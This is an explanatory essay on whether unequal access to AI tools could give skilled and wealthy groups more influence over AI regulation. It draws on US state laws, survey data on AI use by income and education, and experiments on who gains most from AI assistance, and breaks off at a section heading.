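# Unequal access to AI tools and democratic oversight of AI

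## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI augmentation is the use of AI tools to do one's own tasks better, faster or at larger scale. Examples include a student having a chatbot explain a contract before signing it, and a company running hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on its own software. Democratic oversight of AI is how a public and its institutions learn what AI developers and users do, and set and enforce rules for them. Some people worry that augmentation mostly helps those who already have skill and money, and that those people then get more say over how governments regulate AI.

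Democratic oversight of AI takes several forms, most of them visible in the United States in late 2026. Voters choose the people who write the laws. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state rules. Legislatures pass the laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. One legislature can also undo another's work. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override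 state AI laws.

Agencies then write the detailed rules, often after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Courts hear suits from people AI has harmed and from companies that object to a rule. The press uncovers information that neither companies nor officials announce. Outside evaluators, who test AI models without working for the developer, supply technical findings that the other channels mostly can't produce themselves.

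### An invented case

Suppose a state has passed a law on frontier models, and its new AI office proposes a safety rule under it. Developers would have to test each model for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents to the office within three days. The office takes comments for 60 days, and three parties want to submit them.

One is a developer with a policy staff, outside lawyers and a model stronger than anything it sells. It wants a narrow definition of "serious incident". Another is an accountants' association that pays for good AI subscriptions, which its members use daily. The accountants fear that the rule will delay new tools, but they are also liable when a tool gets a client's taxes wrong. The last is a tenants' group with two part-time organisers and free chatbot accounts. Landlords in the state screen applicants with software that runs on the developer's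 models, so the group wants wrongful rejections to count as incidents and the reports to be public.

The setting is close to real ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has separate sections on reporting, disclosure by large developers and rulemaking. The 60 days match the comment period that the same department planned for a rule on buy-now-pay-later loans, as PYMNTS reported in *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*. In Colorado, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney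 general in October 2026 to revisit proposed AI rules, citing conflicts with existing law and a tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### Five steps

For unequal augmentation to give skilled and wealthy groups more say over AI, five things have to hold:

1. Some groups use AI more than others.
2. Users differ in what they gain, in a way that favours those already ahead.
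3. The gain is of use in politics.
4. Officials respond to it.
5. The favoured groups want different AI rules from everyone else.

The claim is that AI widens the difference in influence between the developer and the tenants. Free elections and a free press have always coexisted with great inequality of wealth and influence, a limit that *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) treats as built into present-day democracies. So it isn't enough to show that the developer has more influence than the tenants, because it had more before either of them used AI.

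A group's average boost from AI is roughly the share of its members who use the tools, multiplied by what the average user gains. Say 80% of the accountants use AI and each user improves by 10 points on some performance scale, while 40% of the tenants use it and each user improves by 20. Both groups are then 8 points better off on average, so AI has given neither an advantage over the other. Equal uptake (the share of a group that uses AI) across income and education would refute the step about use, but the claim could still hold because of differences in gain. A levelling effect, meaning a larger gain for people who did worse without AI, would probably weaken the claim more, because it narrows the gap among users and, if large enough, also makes up for lower uptake. A widening effect, meaning a larger gain for people who already did better, would strengthen the claim.

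Seger, Ovadya and colleagues point out in *Democratising AI* that companies promising AI for everyone generally charge for their more powerful tools. An experiment that gives everyone the same model can show a levelling effect, but it provides little evidence about what happens when accountants have a paid plan and tenants have a free one.

A gain at work may not carry over into politics. AI might save an accountant five hours a week without making her any more likely to speak up about AI rules. The argument would fail at this step if people with AI took part in politics no more often, and no more effectively, than people without it. Older research on the web gives some reason to doubt this step. *From the Digital Divide to the Democratic Divide* links the gap between people who use the web for politics and people who don't to motivation as well as skill, and a better tool would not obviously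 make people more motivated.

AI could also help outsiders most. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) predicts that AI will lower linguistic, cognitive and economic barriers to taking part, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes suggestions to use it for translation, moderation and help with drafting proposals. This is quite plausible in the invented case, because a chatbot that explains a long draft rule would help a group with no lawyer more than a company with twenty. But these accounts describe what AI could do, and the people with the least influence may not use it.

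The next step is for officials to respond. Responsiveness is how far officials' decisions follow what a given group wants, and the theories of political influence differ on what drives it. If the state office decides on grounds that AI doesn't affect, such as the wording of the statute or the governor's wish to be re-elected, a better comment letter changes nothing. It also changes nothing if every letter improves at once, because officials can then no longer infer anything from polish.

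Even if some groups do have extra influence, it matters for AI policy only where groups want different rules. If the developer, the accountants and the tenants all favoured the same rule, it would not matter which of them the office heard best. A finding that wealthy and skilled people want about the same AI rules as everyone else would therefore refute the last step of the argument. The argument also assumes that the favoured groups agree with each other, which is doubtful. The accountants, who face liability, may want stricter testing than the developer does. In that case extra influence for educated professionals would work against the industry, and we could learn little about AI companies from evidence about "skilled and wealthy groups" in general.

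### Overseers with weaker tools

Oversight could also weaken without anyone trying to influence officials, if the overseers have weaker AI than those they oversee. In the invented case, the developer can prepare its test results with a model that nobody outside the company has, while the state office has to review them with whatever AI it can buy. Giving every citizen the same chatbot would not narrow the gap between the office and the developer.

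California's SB 53 shows why a state's capacity to evaluate AI matters. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. They think the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York was at an earlier stage in September 2026, when its AI oversight office got its first full-time hire, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

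Outsiders can't easily fill in for a thinly staffed office, because they don't see the material. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) discusses a secure channel for passing safety reports between states because the reports are confidential. Information is also missing about how companies use AI to build their next models. In October 2026, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose this, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Duberry, 2024) adds that governments increasingly depend on a few large companies for the AI in their own services, and that proprietary systems may be closed to public scrutiny.

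This argument would fail if overseers turned out to have the same models as developers and the staff to use them. It would also fail if checking a developer's claims took much less capability than producing them, just as a tax inspector can audit a bank without being able to run one.

### Three levels of the digital divide

Researchers studied the digital divide long before chatbots existed. The term refers to inequality in access to a digital technology (first level), in skill and use (second level), and in the benefits people get from it (third level).

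Research on the first level dealt with physical access to hardware, software and an internet connection. A family lacks this access if, for example, it has no computer or connection at home and the children's school puts homework online. van Dijk (2017), in *Digital Divide*, describes how such gaps typically change over time. Early adopters, who tend to be richer and better educated, pull ahead until most of the population has access, and then the rest catch up. Researchers disagree about how this ends. Some expect "normalisation", with nearly everyone connected. Others expect "stratification", in which some groups stay ahead because they keep buying newer and more expensive technology. For AI, the step about use would fail under normalisation. Under stratification, the gap would persist even though everyone might use some chatbot.

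Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, showed that people who are already online differ in how well they can find information. In 2001 she asked 54 randomly chosen web users from a New Jersey county to find five things online, with no time limit. Tax forms were found by 94% of them, but only 61% found a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, the task people failed most often. Among the 27 people who completed all five tasks, the fastest took two and a half minutes and the slowest about thirty. Hargittai noted that the sample was better educated than internet users in general (40% had a graduate degree), so a lack of schooling probably doesn't explain the failures. The study was small, however, and covered only one suburban area.

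People with similar access and skill can still get different results. *The third-level digital divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) named this level and studied the tangible outcomes of being online. Young men were more likely than women to find a partner online, according to a London School of Economics press release on the study (LSE, 2016). Overall, the benefits went disproportionately to people of higher social status. A related Dutch survey, summarised by van Dijk, found that young and highly educated people benefited most from the internet, and that men and women benefited equally except in politics, where men benefited more.

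Time spent online is a poor guide to how people use the internet. Van Dijk reports that by the mid-2010s, people with little education in some rich countries spent more time online than the highly educated, but more of it went on entertainment and messaging and less on work, study and career. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) raises the possibility that a similar split between work and leisure use of AI could set people on different economic paths. Early evidence on AI fits the older pattern. In a survey of Italian-speaking adults, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that gender, age, education and income shape who starts using chatbots, while training and skill are associated with productive use. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes how people with nominally the same access can have different usage quotas, training and support, so that some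 build AI into their daily work and others only ask it occasional questions.

The older theory also contains a loop. In van Dijk's model, unequal resources lead to unequal access, unequal access leads to unequal participation in society, and unequal participation reinforces the unequal resources. The claim about AI oversight is a special case in which people take part in decisions about the technology itself.

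### What "democratising AI" can mean

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people mean by this.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools easier for many people to obtain and operate. Democratising *development* means letting more people help design and build AI. One example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built to work in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns, for instance through taxes or through a "windfall clause", under which a company promises to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they exceed something like 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

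Only the last of these gives a public any say over the rules. Use, development and profits are all forms of access, and a company can widen all three while keeping every decision to itself. If a million residents of the invented state use the developer's chatbot, they can complain or stop using it, but they have no vote on what the company tests before release or what it must report. Use can help people make themselves heard, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge, because chatbots that draft formal letters may help people complain who would otherwise have felt shut out by poor schooling or a weak grasp of the language. But a letter has an effect only if someone with authority over the developer has to read it and is willing to act on it.

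Access and governance can also conflict, because a public might vote to restrict access. For example, few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from AI tools for drug discovery, and the same tools can be used to find new toxins. Voters who knew this might well prefer to limit the tools to a small number of people, much as laws already restrict certain medicines. Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take precedence in such a conflict, since wide access is good only to the extent that the people it affects want it. By their standard, a state that gave everyone the tool against its residents' wishes would have made AI less democratic, even though more people could use it.

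## Who uses AI tools and who does not

In the United States, people with higher incomes or more education are more likely to use AI. *Who Benefits From AI* (Bailey, 2026) reports that in a US Census Bureau survey of June 2025, 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. The figures were 75% for people with a bachelor's degree and 33% for people who hadn't finished high school. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts) gives slightly lower figures from the same survey for the lowest-income group (40%) and the least educated group (30%).

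These figures include adults who don't use AI themselves but live with someone who does. According to the Atlanta Regional Commission's *Inside Atlanta's AI Habits*, the Bureau asked whether "you or anyone in your household" had used an AI tool for any of eight purposes, and its examples of AI included virtual assistants and online translation. For example, a retired couple counts as using AI if the grandson who lives with them does his homework with ChatGPT.

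Counting households probably inflates the income gap, because richer households tend to contain more adults. Suppose every adult had the same 40% chance of using AI, whatever their income. Then 40% of one-adult households would report AI use, compared with 64% of two-adult households. Non-response is also a problem, because people who ignore an online government survey probably use AI less than people who fill it in. The Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) reports 7,485 responses from a sample of about 30,000 households.

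In March 2026 the Bureau drew a much larger sample of about 136,000 households (Census Bureau, 2026). The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports AI use at work by education, sex and age. About 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, 46% used it to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. The results are not broken down by income, so income comparisons still have to rely on the household figures from June 2025.

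Surveys of individuals also show an income gap. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they ever use AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 25 points higher among upper-income adults than among lower-income ones. This is a large gap, given that Pew's income tiers are much broader than the two extremes in the Census figures.

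The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published figures in January 2026 that show gaps in the use of AI tools of about 21 points by both education and income. The gap by age was far larger (53.6 points), and the gap by sex was small (4.2 points).

Other surveys used different questions and samples. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked people aged 16 to 74 about generative AI in 2025, and Watanabe (2026) analysed the answers by education in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) included people who had never been online, whom web surveys miss, in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows*. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, for *AI and Time at Work*. They recruited participants online without random selection, so I would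 trust the survey's comparisons between groups more than its overall levels.

| Source | When and who | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAFacts, from Census data | June 2025, 7,485 US adults | Anyone in the household, last two months | Income: 77% at $150,000 or more, 40% under $25,000. Education: 75% with a bachelor's degree, 30% without high school. Men 62%, women 52% |
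| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | Ever uses a chatbot | Upper income 66%, middle 49%, lower 41%. Under 30: 66%, 65 and over: 23%. Men 50%, women 47% |
| Watanabe, from Eurostat data | 2025, EU residents aged 16 to 74 | Generative AI tools, last three months | High education 49%, medium 26%, low 22% |
| Hegarty and colleagues | 2024, over 5,500 Australian adults | Recent use of a generative AI tool | Bachelor's degree 62%, high school not completed 21%. Ages 18 to 34: 69%, ages 65 to 74: 16% |
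| Lazer and colleagues | June to August 2026, 20,275 US workers | Uses AI for work at least monthly | Graduate degree 74%, high school only 30% |

In the EU, the divide in AI use is mostly between people with higher education and everyone else. AI use in the least educated group would be lower without teenagers. Eurostat classifies people by the education they have completed, so a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for school counts as having little education. Watanabe found that people with low education used AI more than the average person in Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, probably because of students. In the OECD figures, three-quarters of students use generative AI, compared with 41% of employed people and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

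Usage rates from different surveys are hard to compare. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot, while SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found in May that 65% had used an AI platform in the past week. Some of the difference may be growth, but it is large for three months, and past-week use should be lower than use at any time. Differences in wording and sampling are a more likely explanation. Comparisons between groups within one survey are more reliable.

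### Countries and regions

Gaps between countries are also large. Liu and Wang found that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT traffic as of early 2024 (summarised in Ford and Ford, 2026, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*). According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, use has since grown considerably in low- and middle-income countries, but the gap between richer and poorer countries has kept widening.

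Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, publishes figures on where people use it, adjusted for each place's working-age population. In a sample from February 2026, the top 20 countries had 48% of this adjusted use, up from 45% in November 2025. Within the United States, use became less concentrated, as the top five states' share fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. This convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now estimates that the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

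Claude's users are not representative of AI users in general. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed Americans with the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026 and found that about 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning $100,000 or more. The figure was 60% for ChatGPT and 37% for Meta AI, compared with 50% of all US adults. The Claude estimate comes from only 201 users, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If people in poorer places mostly start with Meta AI or a free version of ChatGPT, Anthropic's data would greatly understate how much those places are catching up in AI use.

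Within the US, cities seem to have more AI users mainly because of who lives in them, not because of location itself. All ten of the largest metropolitan areas were above the national figure for AI use in the June 2025 Census data, according to the Atlanta Regional Commission. But when Ford and Ford compared people of similar age, education, income and other characteristics, they found no significant difference in use between metropolitan residents and others.

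### Why people don't use AI

Subscription prices can't explain why some people use no AI at all, because most users don't pay. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data in which about 2% of US households pay for a generative AI subscription, and a Bank of America figure of about 3% of customers. In Australia, 13.6% of users paid in 2024. Cost could still matter indirectly, for example if a household has only an old phone and a small data allowance.

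Ford and Ford used the Census data to try to separate the effects of income and education. People in households earning $150,000 or more were 21 percentage points more likely to report using AI than similar people in households earning under $25,000. People with a graduate degree were 26 points more likely to report it than similar people with no college education. AI use did not differ significantly by income among households earning less than $50,000, where the cost of devices and internet access would presumably matter most. Ford and Ford conclude that the AI divide is a problem of skills and education, and that subsidised devices and broadband would do little to narrow it.

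Education doesn't fully explain the difference, since 21 points remain after adjusting for it. Ford and Ford didn't adjust for household size, so part of the remaining difference may come from the wording of the question. Part may also reflect differences between jobs that neither education nor telework captures.

Some people don't know about the tools. In Pew's survey, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. Among those who had heard of them, about 51% of lower-income adults and 69% of upper-income adults use chatbots, so lack of awareness accounts for roughly 7 points of the 25-point gap in use between the two groups. Lack of skill is harder to measure. Fewer than a third of non-users said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason they don't use one, but people who don't know what a chatbot could do for them may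 well answer that they aren't interested.

AI use varies a lot by type of job. In Australia, 68% of professionals had recently used generative AI, compared with 32% of labourers and 27% of machinery operators. Ford and Ford found that Americans who telework were 13 percentage points more likely to report AI use than otherwise similar people who don't. Today's tools mostly help with writing, searching and summarising, which a hotel cleaner does much less of at work than an accountant.

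The evidence on employer size is more mixed. In the OECD figures, 52% of large firms and 17% of small ones used AI in 2025. Yet Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found nearly identical use among workers at small and large businesses. Both findings can be true if many workers bring their own tools. Ipsos found that in March 2026, half of the Americans who used AI for work relied only on a personal subscription or free access, and a third used a service their employer provided.

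Employers can also stop people from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in occupations where ChatGPT could be useful and found that the main barriers for non-users were employers' restrictions and a need for training. A small firm that buys no AI tools but lets its staff use free chatbots may therefore have more users than a large firm whose legal department restricts AI use.

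#### Deliberate refusal

Many non-users do not want to start using chatbots. In Pew's survey, six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5% thought it highly likely.

The Census Bureau asked separately whether people had actively opted out of using AI, which is a stronger position than lacking interest. Ford and Ford found that 32% of the non-users who answered yes or no had opted out. Income and education did not predict which non-users had. Among non-users, women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, and teleworkers were about 10 points more likely than others. Black and Hispanic non-users were about 10 points less likely than white ones, and Asian non-users about 35 points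 less likely.

Refusal explains part of the income gap in AI use even if non-users in every income group refuse at the same rate, because poorer groups contain many more non-users. About 61% of people in the lowest income group and 24% in the highest reported no AI use in their household. If a third of non-users in each group have opted out, refusers make up around 20% of the poorest group and 8% of the richest. On these rough numbers, refusal accounts for about 12 points of the 37-point gap, and people who never decided against AI account for the other 25.

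It is debatable whether a gap is unfair when it results from people refusing to use AI, since nobody has kept them from the tools. The gap could still distort oversight. People who refuse to use AI because they distrust it presumably care about how governments regulate it, and if AI makes people more effective in politics, they would be at a disadvantage in debates about that regulation.

### Whether training raises use

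A single training session tripled daily AI use among British women, according to Google research that Bailey cites from the *Financial Times*. Bailey doesn't give the starting level, so use could have risen from 3% to 9% or from 25% to 75%. Bailey also gives no comparison group, and Google has an interest in the result because it sells AI. I'd treat this as a reason to run more trials.

Lazer and colleagues found that about a third of American workers who use AI had received formal training from their employers. Of those, 83% estimated that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without training. Employers probably choose to train the people who have the most use for AI, so training may explain only part of the difference. This comparison covers people who already use AI, as does the Italian survey of 1,906 adults in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*.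 In the Italian survey, AI training was the strongest predictor of using chatbots for learning and creating content, but it did not similarly predict recreational use.

Information alone seems to have less effect. Humlum and Vestergaard told some of the Danish workers what ChatGPT could do in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs but did little to change whether they used it. That may be because people also need time to practise and permission from their employer.

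Much of the training in how to use AI may happen at home. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, analysed surveys of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers for the research organisation RAND. Higher-income parents used AI more than lower-income parents and encouraged their children to use it more, so the income gap in AI use could carry over to the next generation.

### Whether the gaps are closing

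The gap between men and women has narrowed, at least in whether they use AI tools at all. In Pew's surveys, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024 and about equally likely to in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers three polls from 2025, in which the gap in personal use fell from 12 points in April to 7 in August, then rose to 9 in November. Each poll had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, so the rise may be chance. Age gaps have partly narrowed. Pew found that people in their 30s and 40s had caught up with people under 30, while those over 65 remained far behind.

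Income and education gaps have been more persistent. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice, a year apart. Language model use was higher among men, younger people, college graduates, and people with higher incomes, analytical jobs or better internet skills. The gaps did not appear to be shrinking, and many seemed to be growing. People who lean Democratic also used language models more, though in Pew's 2026 survey 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots.

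Browsing records, which don't depend on people's memory, show the same trend for an earlier period. Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits* describes a study in which Michael Blank and two colleagues examined more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. By the end, 16% had used ChatGPT at least once. Households earning over $100,000 were much more likely to have started using it, did so sooner, and more often continued. The gap widened over the period.

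If the gap in AI use widens early on, that is weak evidence of whether it will last. Richer people usually adopt a technology first, so the gap grows for a while whether everyone else later catches up (normalisation) or some groups stay behind (stratification). Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only once most of the richer group has adopted the technology.

Watanabe avoided this problem by comparing AI with the internet at a similar level of overall use. In Spain, for example, 38% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 37% had used the internet in 2003. The gap between people with high and low education was 56 points for the internet (71% against 15%) and 30 points for AI (51% against 20%). Watanabe could match 16 European countries this way, and the AI gap was smaller in 15 of them. The median gap was 29 points for AI and 56 for the internet.

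This is the best evidence that AI is spreading more equally than the internet did, but it has serious limits. Europeans are better educated than they were 20 years ago, and the difference fell from about 28 percentage points to 10 or 11 in two checks that accounted for education when choosing which years to compare. The result was also fragile when Watanabe used ratios instead of percentage points. The matched countries exclude most of northern and western Europe, where the internet spread early. Eurostat asked only whether people had used AI at all in a three-month period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with one all day.

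### Any use and heavy use

How much people use AI probably matters more for their influence than whether they have ever tried it. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe is unlikely to use one to analyze a 90-page draft rule.

Heavy users of AI are still a minority of workers. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, in which 50% used AI in their jobs but only 13% did so daily. In the March 2026 Census figures, 24% of the workers who used AI at work had used it every day in the last week, which is also about 13% of all workers. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, the 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week with AI accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

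Men and women now clearly differ more in how often they use AI than in whether they use it. Pew found that they were almost equally likely to use chatbots at all, but 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily. The gap was larger at work. The Census Bureau found that among workers who used AI, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the last week.

Differences in how much people use AI are less clear for income and education, because whether people use it at all still varies so much with both. Education predicts both whether people use AI and how much they use it. Ford and Ford counted how many of seven purposes, such as schoolwork or brainstorming, a household used AI for. Among households that used AI, those of respondents with a graduate degree used it for 23% more purposes than those of otherwise similar respondents with no college. Income made little difference to the number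 of purposes, except that the richest group had about 15% more than the poorest. But the number of purposes is a weak measure of intensity, since a programmer who runs AI agents for ten hours a day may use them for only one purpose.

The income gap is much larger for daily use. Bailey reports that in a *Financial Times* and Focaldata poll of American and British workers, more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. That ratio is nearly four to one, whereas Pew's ratio of upper- to lower-income adults who use AI at all is 1.6 to one. The two surveys covered different people and defined income differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. The meaning of "daily" also varies between surveys. About a quarter of US adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots daily, but Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* puts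 the share using AI at least six days a week at 8% in March. By August it was 19%, so estimates of heavy use from early 2026 are already out of date.

A levelling effect would have to be large enough to offset these gaps in use. If any use is enough to benefit, lower-income users would have to gain about 1.6 times as much as upper-income users for the two groups to benefit equally on average. If only daily users benefit, and the *Financial Times* poll is about right, they would have to gain nearly four times as much.

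## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more

Many experiments have measured how the gains from AI differ between people, though mostly by skill, experience or education, not income. Most found that AI helped weaker performers more. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of generative AI. AI narrowed the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them, which cover copywriting, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which cover investment analysis, running a small business and debating.

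### Early experiments

The idea that AI helps weaker performers more comes largely from four studies of tools that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random subset use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, put the improvement in quality at about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) and the time saved at about 0.83. People who had done worse without AI gained more.

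*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work over 40% higher in quality. Those who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by about 17%. On a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants with AI did worse than those without it.

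Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. On average, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and lower-skilled agents gained roughly 30 to 34%. The economist Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

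The best customer service agents may gain little from AI partly because they often ignore its suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%. Average customer ratings appear to have risen from 2.18 to 2.98 for the weakest fifth and slipped from 4.01 to 3.85 for the strongest. Some of the rise would probably have happened without AI, because agents who land in the bottom fifth partly through bad luck tend to do better afterwards.

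The largest early study of programmers combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers. Cui and colleagues gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. Access raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more.

All four studies compare people with similar jobs or schooling. A consultant in the lower half at Boston Consulting Group would rank near the top of most other groups, so the finding that AI narrows the gap between consultants is weak evidence about its effect on the gap between groups such as accountants and tenants.

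### An experiment on education

Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to compare people whom employers would rarely put in the same job. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The 520 less educated participants had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one. The 654 more educated participants had completed more than half of a degree, and about 70% had finished.

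All participants did the same task and could earn up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards, roughly 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage. They received an email from the boss of an invented business (a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop) about a problem, with a report that contained text, a figure and a table. They had to write back, answer three questions about what was going wrong, and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

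Two-thirds of the score was for content and one-third for writing. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded every answer ten times against a fixed rubric. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9, which reduces the concern that an AI grader might be biased towards AI-written text.

The table gives the results, with scores in standard deviations above the average of less educated participants without AI.

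| Outcome | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, had AI for the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

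AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.834, closing about three-quarters of the gap between them. Access to AI also mattered more than education, since less educated participants with AI scored far above more educated participants without it. The 0.408 difference in gains is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.65. The estimated remaining gap was 0.139, and the true gap could be zero.

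AI did not even out how fast more and less educated people worked. The more educated finished about 1.5 minutes faster with AI and the less educated about 1.0 minute faster, though this difference may be due to chance.

The chat logs show differences in how people used the assistant that might help explain any remaining gap. Both groups used it about the same amount, sending almost three messages on average and asking for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. But the more educated were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work with the assistant in a structured way. The less educated were 10 points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer unchanged. These differences are fairly small, and Cruces and colleagues treat them as associations, not causes.

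#### After the researchers removed the tool

As soon as participants submitted their answers, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to answer two multiple-choice questions and explain the root cause of the problem to a boss who supposedly hadn't read the email. On average, participants who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, although earlier studies had found that people who let AI do their thinking can do worse afterwards than people who never had it. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The gain for the more educated was 0.071, which could be chance.

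Most of the levelling disappeared once people no longer had AI. The gap was then 0.200 among people who had been given AI and 0.300 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Even taking the estimates at face value, AI closed three-quarters of the gap while people had it and only a third afterwards. The questions also came immediately and concerned the same problem, so they tested whether people understood the answer they had just sent, not whether AI had made them better at solving the next problem.

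Among people who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who worked quickly scored about as well on it as those who took their time (1.97 against 1.88), but much worse on the later questions (0.07 against 0.73). People chose how long to spend, so part of this difference may reflect diligence. Still, it suggests that a tenants' organiser could file an excellent comment on a draft rule with AI's help and then struggle to answer questions about it at a hearing.

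The experiment's conditions favoured levelling. Every participant in the AI group had the same assistant, a short tutorial and the report already loaded. All participants had access to a personal computer, belonged to a survey panel and were willing to finish a demanding task (35% of eligible people dropped out, at similar rates with and without AI). Without such help, less educated people might have more trouble getting the same use out of a chatbot.

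### Studies in which stronger performers gained more

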